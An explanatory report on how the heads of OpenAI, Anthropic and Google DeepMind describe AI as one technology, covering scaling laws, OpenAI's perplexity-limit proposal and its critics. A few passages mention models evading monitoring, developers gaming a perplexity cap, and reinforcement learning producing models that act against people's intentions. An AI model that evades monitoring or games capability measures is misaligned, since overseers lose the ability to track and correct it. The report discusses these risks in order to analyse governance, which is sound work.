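# How Altman, Amodei and Hassabis speak of AI as a single transformative technology

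## What Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have said

Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis are the best-known public voices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop many of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In essays and interviews since 2024, all three have said that AI will in time remake science, medicine and work. They speak of it as one thing with one path of progress and one overall effect on the world, which this report calls the single-technology framing. The word "AI" also covers a bank's credit-scoring software and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, so a claim that holds for one system may fail for another.

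Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Amodei, a biologist by training, worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Hassabis was a chess prodigy, a video game developer and a neuroscientist before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He gave his 2025 and 2026 interviews as chief executive of the company, now called Google DeepMind.

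### The terms

Deep learning is a method of training a many-layered neural network on data until it finds patterns that nobody wrote down as rules. For example, a network can learn to recognise cats from labelled photographs. A large language model (LLM), such as OpenAI's GPT-4, is a network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Its makers then adapt it to answer questions and carry out tasks. Generative AI is the wider class of systems that produce text, images, code or other content. It includes Sora, a video generator that OpenAI has dropped.

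Predictive AI estimates what will happen to a person or a case to guide a decision. For example, a lender's software scores how likely an applicant is to default. A specialised system does one kind of task, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ, but it roughly means a system that matches people at most mental tasks. A hypothetical example is a single system that could keep a firm's accounts and plan a chemistry experiment as well as the people who now do those jobs. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person.

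These categories overlap because some are methods and others are uses. GPT-4 and AlphaFold both rest on deep learning. A lender may score default risk with a simple statistical formula and no neural network.

### Altman

Altman (2024) gave an early, compact statement of this framing in *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of 23 September 2024. He wrote that technology had taken people from the Stone Age to the Agricultural Age and then to the Industrial Age, and that computing power, energy and human will would now take them to the Intelligence Age. He explained how this became possible in three words, "deep learning worked", and added that the method got predictably better with scale and that people kept putting more resources into it. Scale, or scaling, here means using more computing power, more data and a larger network.

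Altman based this view on his claim that humanity had found an algorithm that could truly learn "any distribution of data", or the underlying rules that produce the data. A distribution is the pattern of what occurs and how often, such as which words tend to follow which in English. If one algorithm can learn any such pattern, translation and medical diagnosis are the same problem with different data. Altman therefore treated the remaining obstacles as details and thought it a mistake to get distracted by any one of them. He expected virtual tutors and AI assistants that coordinate medical care, and eventually a repaired climate, a space colony and "the discovery of all of physics".

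Altman also wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". Counted from the day of the essay, 2,000 days end in March 2030 and 3,000 days in December 2032. He allowed that it could take longer, but was confident that it would arrive. He wrote that the story would not be entirely positive, and that labour markets could change significantly, although most jobs would change more slowly than people think. He also warned that if the world built too little infrastructure, AI would become a scarce resource that countries fight over and mostly a tool for the rich. These reservations concern timing, cost and who benefits, and in all of them Altman still treats AI as a single technology.

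In *The Gentle Singularity*, written in June 2025, Altman described the takeoff as already under way rather than as a prospect. He expected systems that could work out novel insights in 2026, and thought that robots able to do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. The first forecast has held. By the end of November 2026, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) counts this result among the causes of that autumn's alarm and excitement.

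In the 2025 essay, Altman also described progress as a single path. He wrote that exponential progress looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back, "but it's one smooth curve". He expected progress to reinforce itself, since AI tools already helped researchers build better AI and robots might one day build more robots. He also treated intelligence as a commodity whose cost should eventually fall to near that of electricity. A year later, he still described progress as exponential, with no single moment of take-off, according to *奥特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of a July 2026 interview.

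In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman used "AI" broadly enough to cover both social media feeds and superintelligence. He defined the alignment problem as getting AI systems to act towards what people collectively want over the long term, and in passing gave social media feeds as an example of "misaligned AI". The software behind a feed estimates what a user will keep watching, which makes it a form of predictive AI. Altman used it to illustrate a problem he wanted solved before the world makes superintelligence cheap and widely available.

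During 2026 Altman began to separate how fast the technology improves from how fast it changes anything. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, by 龙 for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, summarises a podcast in which he judged AGI to be very close and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to be near the threshold. But in an August interview, reported by the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) in *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026), he admitted that he had been wrong in 2023 to think GPT-4 would quickly upend the software industry, because he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people. He gave himself as an example, saying that he still opened his emails, copied and pasted, and kept to-do lists by hand, even with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, available.

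### Altman's argument against a single superintelligence

In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, an interview published on 29 October by the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), Altman argued against a future with one dominant AI. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI: OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future*, reports that Altman would rather see "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than one AI with an IQ of a trillion. His reason was that society, for all its flaws, is robust because many people collaborate and keep each other in check. He had worried that AI would drift towards one centralised mind, and now thought teams of agents that check and compete with each other were a more promising direction.

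He had expressed the same preference to his staff earlier that month. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that he told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. 虎嗅网's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026) lists them: an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a merger of the leading laboratories, or one company so far ahead that it can stop everyone else. Altman leaned towards the regulator and opposed the last option. He also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors while the world decided.

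Altman is still speaking of AI as one thing here. Many systems controlled by different people can all be the same kind of technology, just as electricity is one technology even in a country with hundreds of power stations under rival owners. Altman (2026) had made a similar comparison in *Our principles*, predicting that what people can do with AI will dwarf what they could do with steam engines or electricity. He also puts his trillion AIs and the single giant mind on the same scale of intelligence, with the trillion AIs slightly above people and the single mind absurdly far above.

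*Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification*, The Decoder's article on the April principles, points out that Altman contrasted concentrated power with access for users and did not mention competing providers. By that logic, a trillion agents could run on the models of a handful of companies, including OpenAI.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed using a scale of intelligence as a policy tool in *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI paper they signed, dated 30 November 2026. They held that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI and also necessary to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under their two proposed principles, the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers must show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new capability threshold.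 They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not set the first limit or name anyone to check compliance. The education writer Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, read it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That complaint is fair about a limit without a number, but a little too strong about the proposal as a whole, because Altman and Brockman tied the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what the models do.

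### Amodei

Amodei set out his hopes in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024. He disliked the term AGI, which he found imprecise and loaded with science-fiction baggage, and wrote of "powerful AI" instead. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats the definition in full. It has six parts:

- In pure intelligence the model beats a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
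- It can use everything available to a person who works at a computer, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It works on its own at tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its developers can turn the hardware that trained it to running millions of copies, each of which takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
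- The copies can pursue unrelated tasks or work together as people do, perhaps with some groups of them fine-tuned for particular jobs.

Amodei sums up his definition as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It starts from a level of ability and leaves the method open, whereas Altman's essay started from a method. Amodei expected something similar in form to today's LLMs, but allowed for a different architecture, different training or several interacting models. He treats AI as a single technology because of what it can do. The definition also includes millions of independent agents, which are one technology in a second sense because they are all copies of the same model.

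The best-known forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* is that powerful AI could compress the biological and medical progress of the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. This tenfold speed-up is modest compared with millions of copies thinking at 10 to 100 times human speed, because Amodei thought other factors limit what intelligence can achieve. Cells and animals take time to grow, and experiments on them take time to run. Some fields lack data that more thinking cannot replace. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and the need for consent slow people down, and the laws of physics cannot be broken. He adapted an idea from economics, the marginal return to intelligence, which is how much an extra unit of intelligence adds when something else is in short supply. He expected intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, but never all of them.

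Amodei did not expect the same gains everywhere, either. He was more confident about medicine than about economic growth in poor countries, and he saw no strong reason to think that AI would by its nature favour democracy and peace. So even his most optimistic essay departs from the idea that AI will have one overall effect. The same AI systems might cure diseases and leave politics no better, depending on what people do with them.

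Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer. In January 2026 he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further out. His earliest date had therefore moved to 2027, about as far ahead as the earlier forecast had been. He based his view mainly on the scaling laws, the finding that AI systems get predictably better at essentially every measurable cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about risk, states that AI might not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagined and that he did not mean to convey "certainty or even likelihood". Yet he also called the coming passage "turbulent and inevitable", which is hard to reconcile with those hedges.

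In his two essays of autumn 2026, Amodei turned from where AI is heading to how fast it is advancing. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still believed that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He now counted those years from the present, rather than from the arrival of powerful AI as he had in 2024. But he also wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that developers must slow down so that work on the risks can keep up.

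Amodei (2026) published the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, the same day as OpenAI's statement. He proposed legislation on five principles, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people in the loop. He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are large, and that developers can build it safely. Anthropic took some first steps on its own. Landymore reports that it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

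A speed limit on AI makes sense only if AI is something that can have a speed, so Amodei's proposal fits well with the framing of AI as a single technology. But although he writes of "AI" throughout, the rules would bind only developers of the most advanced models. They would not apply to a lender's model for predicting defaults, where there is no frontier whose progress could be paced.

### Hassabis

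Hassabis's most repeated comparison is with the Industrial Revolution. In August 2025 he told the Guardian that AI would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and maybe ten times faster. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes him describing AGI on the podcast 20VC as "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed". He used the figures again in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, where he multiplied them to get "a hundred X" because the change would take a decade instead of a century.

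The figure of a hundred refers to the rate of change. If the Industrial Revolution brought one unit of change over 100 years, it averaged a hundredth of a unit a year. Ten units over ten years is one unit a year, which is a hundred times the rate but only ten times the total. Hassabis thought even this was probably an underestimate, but he gave no unit for "impact", so the figure is better taken as a way to convey magnitude than as a forecast anyone could check. He told the Stanford audience that economists tend to ask him where the effect is in gross domestic product, and that their scepticism astounds him.

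Hassabis believed in a general technology before the present boom. DeepMind's business plan in 2010 was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. At Stanford, he called AI "maybe the general purpose technology" and thought AGI was a few years away, perhaps in 2030, plus or minus a year. He expected that people looking back in ten years would see that they had been standing in the "foothills of the singularity".

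Yet Hassabis departs from the single-technology framing more often than the other two. He said he had talked of foothills because several technologies and uses were coming together, "not any one thing." He calls AlphaFold "a specialized hybrid system" because it uses many of the ideas found in general-purpose systems, but DeepMind built it for protein folding. He would have preferred researchers to build AGI slowly in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, perhaps ten years later than now, and to break off pieces along the way to make more specialised systems for curing diseases. On this account, society can get much of the medical benefit before AGI arrives. He says chatbots ended that plan because transformers, the network design behind LLMs, worked so surprisingly well on language that a commercial race began.

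Hassabis also thinks that important parts are missing. On 20VC he listed continuous learning, long-term planning, better memory architectures and greater consistency. He said that scaling still brings gains, though somewhat smaller ones than at the start. He called current systems "jagged intelligences" because they do some things amazingly well but can fail at elementary ones when a person rephrases the question. Jaggedness has since become the usual word for this unevenness. He therefore considered AI "a bit overhyped" for the present and the coming year, but very underappreciated on a scale of about ten years. The ten-year view holds only if the missing parts are developed.

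### Common ground and disagreements

All three compare AI with an era or with a technology that defined one, and put science and medicine first among its benefits. They also speak of the dangers in the singular, as what "this technology" might do, so they use the same framing to warn as well as to promote. Altman and Amodei have asked for limits on their own products. Hassabis wants regulation that is light and quick enough to keep up with the science.

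Altman, Amodei and Hassabis disagree about what the single technology is. In 2024 Altman described it as an algorithm plus resources and treated the rest as detail. Amodei puts similar trust in scaling but defines the technology by what it can do. Hassabis expects one general system eventually but thinks several inventions are needed first. They also differ on what could slow the technology's effects. Amodei included the slowness of laboratories and institutions in his forecast from the start, whereas Altman began to stress inertia only after three years of watching companies change more slowly than he had expected.

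Altman gave 2030 to 2032 for superintelligence, Amodei gave 2026 or later for powerful AI, and Hassabis gave 2030 for AGI. Each man means something different by his term, so the dates are further apart than they look. An outsider cannot average them, or declare one of them right when a given system appears.

At Stanford, Hassabis complained that some of his peers were "way too certain" in their pronouncements and suggested that motives such as raising money might lie behind some of the messaging. The criticism fits only some of their statements, since Altman and Amodei both wrote that their dates could be wrong. Hassabis's own estimate, 2030 give or take a year, has the narrowest margin of the three. He leaves the outcome open, saying that the future is "still to be written" and that much of it depends on what people do in the next few years.

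## Four senses in which AI might be one technology

Someone who calls AI a single technology may be making any of four claims:

- AI is one research field.
- One learning method, deep learning, produces most of what people now call AI.
- AI systems improve along one line that somebody can measure.
- One general-purpose model does nearly everything, or soon will.

Any of these can be true without the others. Electric motors all work on one principle, for example, but a toothbrush motor cannot lift a crane's load.

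AI is a research field, but that does little to show that it is one technology. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the name to a funding proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth in 1956. She calls it a marketing term even then, because its inventors needed a single name for work on programming languages, computational complexity, neural networks and much else. During the "AI winters", when funders lost interest, researchers kept working on practical problems such as speech and theorem proving, often without the label. So the shared name is no evidence that progress on one of these problems helps with another.

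All three leaders make claims that depend on AI being one technology in more than name. Altman's 2024 essay depends on a shared method, because it starts from an algorithm that can learn any pattern in data, and on a single line of progress, because he expects that algorithm to keep improving with scale. It doesn't require a single model, since his trillion AIs could be many models built in the same way. Amodei leaves the method open but defines powerful AI as one model that beats Nobel laureates in most fields, so his argument depends on a general-purpose model. His speed limit also requires a measurable line of progress, since nobody can enforce a limit on something they can't measure. Hassabis's medical hopes depend on much less, because he thinks specialised systems could deliver many of them. His comparison with ten industrial revolutions does require a general system, because it is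 a claim about AGI.

### The argument for one path

The case for the single-technology framing has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Deep learning lies behind most recent gains.
2. It improves predictably with scale.
3. Gains on one kind of task carry over to others.
4. People can therefore discuss AI as one thing with one path.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that he thinks most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a network to predict a very large body of data, though from afar AI may look like older software, with diverse techniques that each target some capability. If he is right, chatbots, coding agents and mathematical provers all get their intelligence from the same process, and whatever improves that process improves all of them.

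### One method can make many products

The premise about deep learning is the easiest to accept, but little follows from it, as Bender's three meanings of "generalisation" help to show.

In the narrowest sense, a system generalises if it performs well on data it has not seen before, as when a network trained on 10,000 chest X-rays reads a new one correctly. In another sense, an algorithm generalises if engineers can reuse it on different data. The same training procedure might produce an X-ray reader and a speech transcriber, but the X-ray reader can't transcribe speech. In the most ambitious sense, a single system learns as flexibly as people do. Bender considers this sense far more problematic, and argues that researchers have treated very large datasets and collections of subtasks as proof of generality without demonstrating it.

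Altman's remark about learning "any distribution of data" describes a reusable algorithm and what developers could train with it. A hospital that wants AI to read X-rays still needs a system trained and tested on X-rays.

A good reply is that general-purpose models have closed much of the gap between a shared method and a shared product. Bender lists protein prediction, chess, translation and answering questions, and writes that each is done by a separate, purpose-built system. That is true of many of the systems she cites, but it is out of date as a general description, since one LLM can now translate, answer questions and write software. The method doesn't guarantee a general product, but developers have used it to make one. How general that product is depends on whether gains on one task carry over to others.

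### What a scaling law predicts

The claim that deep learning improves predictably with scale refers to prediction loss. During pretraining, the stage in which an LLM learns to predict text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the piece that actually came next. The prediction loss is the average of this value over many pieces. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that loss. A perplexity of 7.4 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely options.

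*Scaling Laws*, an online textbook chapter, describes how this loss depends smoothly on the size of the network, the amount of training text and the computing power. The relationship is a power law, meaning that it is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and it holds over many orders of magnitude. Developers can therefore fit the line to small, cheap models before they commit a year of computing to a large one.

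Suppose a model starts with a loss of 2.0, the exponent is 0.05 and the loss could in principle fall to zero. If C is computing power as a multiple of the starting amount, then loss = 2.0 × C^(−0.05). Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%.

| Computing power | Prediction loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.00 | 7.4 |
| 10× | 1.78 | 5.9 |
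| 100× | 1.59 | 4.9 |
| 1,000× | 1.42 | 4.1 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by the same percentage, so the absolute gains shrink. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power, so predictable improvement can still be very expensive.

Real text also has some unpredictability that no model can remove, such as what a novelist will name the next character. If this accounted for 1.0 of the original loss of 2.0, ten times the computing power would reduce the loss only to 1.89.

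A bigger problem for the single-technology framing is that the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose that 10 words in every 1,000 are answers to sums, and that a model raises the probability it gives each right answer from 1% to 99%. The model has become excellent at arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.05. The loss would have fallen just as much if the model had given each of the other 990 words about 5% more probability and got no better at arithmetic. A developer can therefore forecast the loss without knowing which abilities the model will gain.

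### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In his November 2026 post, Pachocki proposed perplexity as a metric "to compare between model developers and inform shared safety standards". He published OpenAI's measurements, although competitors can see from them where the company stands, because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. He wants developers to agree on common limits and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

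overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures, which are logarithms of perplexity and so equivalent to loss. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. That is a fall of less than a quarter from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

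If capability really does follow this number, then AI has a single line of progress. But the number covers only pretraining. Developers then put the model through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to the proposal, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it misses this second stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures behind that objection, with Anthropic's internal capability score beside the loss:

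| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores 12 points below o3. A limit on loss alone would therefore stop GPT-4.5 before o3, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) points out.

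The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the data but notices the same problem over a longer period. OpenAI's score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its products improved a great deal. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining, much of it from reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3.

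Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much of the models' progress is not reflected in perplexity. He took 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index from their release dates and the perplexity of their underlying pretrained models, with an R² of 0.90. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

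If the result carries over to the leading laboratories' private models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, especially since a cap would push developers to put all their effort into the later stages. He thinks halving the speed might still be worthwhile.

The measurement also has problems. Developers use different training data and split text into pieces differently, so Mowshowitz warns against comparing scores between model families. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artefact, partly because OpenAI measured it on code, which recent models see more of in training. Ivanov found that results on code, web text and other data were strongly correlated, so the use of code may matter less than Ord feared, at least for downloadable models.

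A developer could also make the score look worse on purpose. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur, but it could still be arbitrarily capable. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks developers could evade a limit in ways like this while giving up almost nothing. He also fears that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

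Pachocki has a reply to the main objection. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据* (杨, 2026) reports that he regards prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to draw out abilities that a model already has from pretraining. GPT-4 could reason through intermediate steps well enough to make OpenAI's later reasoning models possible. On this view, the later stages matter, but they can only work with what pretraining provides.

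This is plausible, and it would explain why reinforcement learning succeeded when it did. But the o1 and GPT-4o figures show that the score does not reflect a large part of what users get. Pachocki acknowledges that such methods can greatly improve a model's performance without lowering its perplexity.

### One line or several

A broader index might be a better measure than perplexity, such as the one Ivanov used, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from the results of many tests. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rises steadily enough to look like one path, but the pace increased by 90% in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. So progress sped up when developers changed their training methods, as well as when they used more computing power.

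This matters for anyone who plans around the line. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that lawmakers in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China largely assumed that more advanced AI would come from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. OpenAI's recent figures count against his suggestion that pretraining might be hitting a wall, but his complaint about the assumption still holds, because the main source of progress has changed twice in about three years.

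Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a limit on how fast AI advances. Kaplan, its chief science officer, would track several measures that could rise at different rates: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

### Whether gains spread

An index can always combine many test scores into one number, but that number is meaningful only if the scores rise together. Amodei claimed that gains do carry over in this way. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he said that with more computing power and data, relatively simple algorithms "get better at all kinds of cognitive tasks across the board".

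Robotics offers some support. In *RT-2*, Anthony Brohan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) took models trained on images and text from the web and trained them further on recordings of robots at work. Robots controlled by these models could then follow some instructions about things the recordings did not cover, such as picking out the extinct animal from a group of toys. Controlling a robot arm is very different from reading web pages, so this is hard to explain if every skill needs its own system. But the robots learned no new motions from the web data, only new ways to use the ones they already had.

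Hassabis's remark about "jagged intelligences", which The Decoder reported, counts against seeing AI as one technology in this sense. A model may be excellent at one task and poor at another, even within the same job. For example, an AI agent might monitor training runs reliably but fail at most attempts to write the code that serves models to users.

Jaggedness is compatible with the claim that gains spread. Suppose a model succeeds at 10% of one kind of task and 40% of another, and both rates double. Both skills have improved, but the gap between them has grown from 30 percentage points to 60. Jaggedness does undermine inferences from one task to another. A firm whose AI agent monitors training runs well has learned little about whether to trust it with the serving code.

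Some of the breadth may also come from training models on specific skills. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice settings where a model attempts tasks and gets feedback. A model trained on both law and programming could become good at both without either skill improving the other. An outsider who sees only the final scores can't easily tell whether a gain came from targeted training or spilled over from another skill.

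Defenders of general AI can fairly answer that people's abilities are uneven too. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes an essay in which scholars at UC San Diego define general intelligence as breadth across many domains and depth within them. Its lead author, Chen, says AGI need not be perfect, since no human knows everything or solves every problem. By that standard, a model could be general and still fail at some easy tasks.

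Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* treats intelligence as one general problem-solving ability that applies across domains. He acknowledges that some researchers see it as a collection of separate abilities, but leaves that debate for another time. His forecasts still partly depend on the answer. If intelligence is one ability, a model that proves theorems should soon be good at planning experiments too, but if it is a collection, each skill could develop at a different time.

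### How far the conclusion follows

The argument works best for general-purpose models from the leading laboratories. They share a method, and their average capability has risen fast enough that people can sensibly discuss its direction and speed. The argument works much less well for everything else called AI. A bank's existing credit-scoring software, for example, does not become more accurate when LLMs improve.

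Even for the leading models, a single path is a poor guide to which abilities will come next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, responded to OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects the next new abilities in the range 0.68 to 0.70 but does not specify what they will be, and according to 杨, people do not yet have tests that could assess them.

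## The charge that the framing blurs what different systems can do

Critics of the single-technology framing argue that it leads people to treat one kind of system's success as evidence about another kind, because both are called "AI". For example, when a chatbot passes a law exam, a court official may become more willing to believe that AI can predict which defendants will reoffend, even though the software that scores defendants has not improved.

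### Two versions of the charge

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the best-known version of this charge in *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They imagine a world where people have only the word "vehicle" for cars, bicycles, buses and spacecraft. People there argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment without realising that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. When there is a breakthrough in rocketry, the media report that vehicles have become faster, so people call their dealers to ask when the faster models will arrive. Fraudsters thrive because buyers don't know which claims to believe.

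Their real example is ChatGPT and the software banks use to evaluate loan applicants. They argue that the two differ in how they work, what people use them for, who uses them and how they fail. They call the progress of generative AI "genuine and remarkable", though they consider its products immature and unreliable. They write that predictive AI often does not work at all. They object that the success of chatbots gives other AI products credibility they have not earned.

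Bender goes further and calls lumping different systems together "part of the marketing pitch", because it suggests that one piece of technology does jobs as different as chess and translation. A technology that could do all of them would seem to learn as flexibly as a person. Her list of products called AI includes software that purports to identify criminals from photographs of their faces.

Narayanan and Kapoor's charge would hold even if chatbots were as good as their makers believe, because it concerns what buyers wrongly infer about other products. Bender's charge applies to chatbots too, because she thinks the impression of general ability comes from adding up the work of separate systems. A general-purpose model that did the work of many of those systems would therefore weaken her charge.

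Narayanan and Kapoor hope that clearer language will help people tell the types of AI apart and stop buying the kinds that don't work. The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point*, a review of their book, finds this naive. The reviewer argues that police forces and border authorities may want predictive systems whether or not the systems are accurate, so clearer language would not change their minds. This is a fair objection to the remedy, but the distinction between the types still holds.

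In a reply to Altman's 2024 essay, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge accepted as "objectively true" that deep learning worked and got predictably better with scale. It doubted that the essay was a disguised investor pitch, because OpenAI already had more willing investors than it needed. It objected mainly to Altman's phrase "to a shocking degree of precision", arguing that people around the world made a game of tricking the latest model into absurd answers.

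This objection is partly mistaken. Altman used the phrase to describe how closely improvement follows computing power and data, and a model can improve as predicted while still giving absurd answers. But the misreading is easy, because within a few lines Altman moved from a regularity researchers had measured to a promise that his industry would solve the remaining problems.

### From AlphaFold to a virtual biologist

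Amodei's use of AlphaFold is a good test of the charge because he bases a conclusion about general AI partly on the success of a specialised system.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold uses the chain's sequence and the sequences of related proteins from other organisms, because positions that tend to change together across species probably touch in the folded protein. It predicts coordinates for the protein's atoms and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. DeepMind trained the version it presented in 2020 on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental results that laboratories had been adding to for about 50 years. AlphaFold can't propose an experiment or judge whether a drug is safe.

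In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes a common view among biologists that AI can analyse data but cannot produce more or better data. He replies that they should think of AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. He offers AlphaFold and AlphaProteo, DeepMind's system for designing proteins, as a proof of principle, "albeit with a narrow tool in a narrow domain".

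So Amodei himself makes the distinction that the critics ask for, but the inference is still weak. AlphaFold's success is good evidence that a trained network can find regularities that decades of physics modelling had missed. It is much weaker evidence that a language model could plan a year of experiments, because there is no archive of correct research plans comparable to the 170,000 protein structures used to train AlphaFold. Amodei lists the shortage of clear, unambiguous data as one of the main obstacles in biology. Protein structure was unusual because laboratories had already done much to remove that obstacle.

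However, his forecast does not depend much on AlphaFold. His main argument for a tenfold speed-up comes from the history of biology. A tiny number of researchers make most of the major discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many discoveries also don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. If biology is short of talent, a large supply of artificial talent should speed it up.

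This argument depends on whether general-purpose models become good biologists, and it would be just as strong if AlphaFold did not exist. Amodei makes the condition explicit when he writes "if our core hypothesis about AI progress is correct".

### General-purpose models and protein design

An experiment that OpenAI ran with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks now provides some evidence on that condition. GPT-5 designed batches of experiments, an automated laboratory carried them out, and the model used the results to plan the next batch. The companies repeated this cycle six times. R&D World reports that this cut the cost of producing a standard test protein by 40%, to $422 a gram. GPT-5 worked much as Amodei's virtual biologist would, but on the small problem of making one familiar protein at a lower cost.

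Anthropic tried a harder task, designing binders, which are small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target and can be a first step towards a drug. Its *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) reports that Claude designed successful binders for 14 of 15 targets, and that between 22% and 35% of its individual designs bound to their targets.

Several protein specialists thought Claude was getting too much credit. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, explains that Claude coordinated specialised models that protein designers already use every day. Claude also had a prompt of about 30,000 tokens, or pieces of text, on how to run a design campaign. Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, attributes the high success rate mainly to ESMFold2, a new specialised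 model that predicts protein structures. Anthropic's prompt told Claude to score the designs with it.

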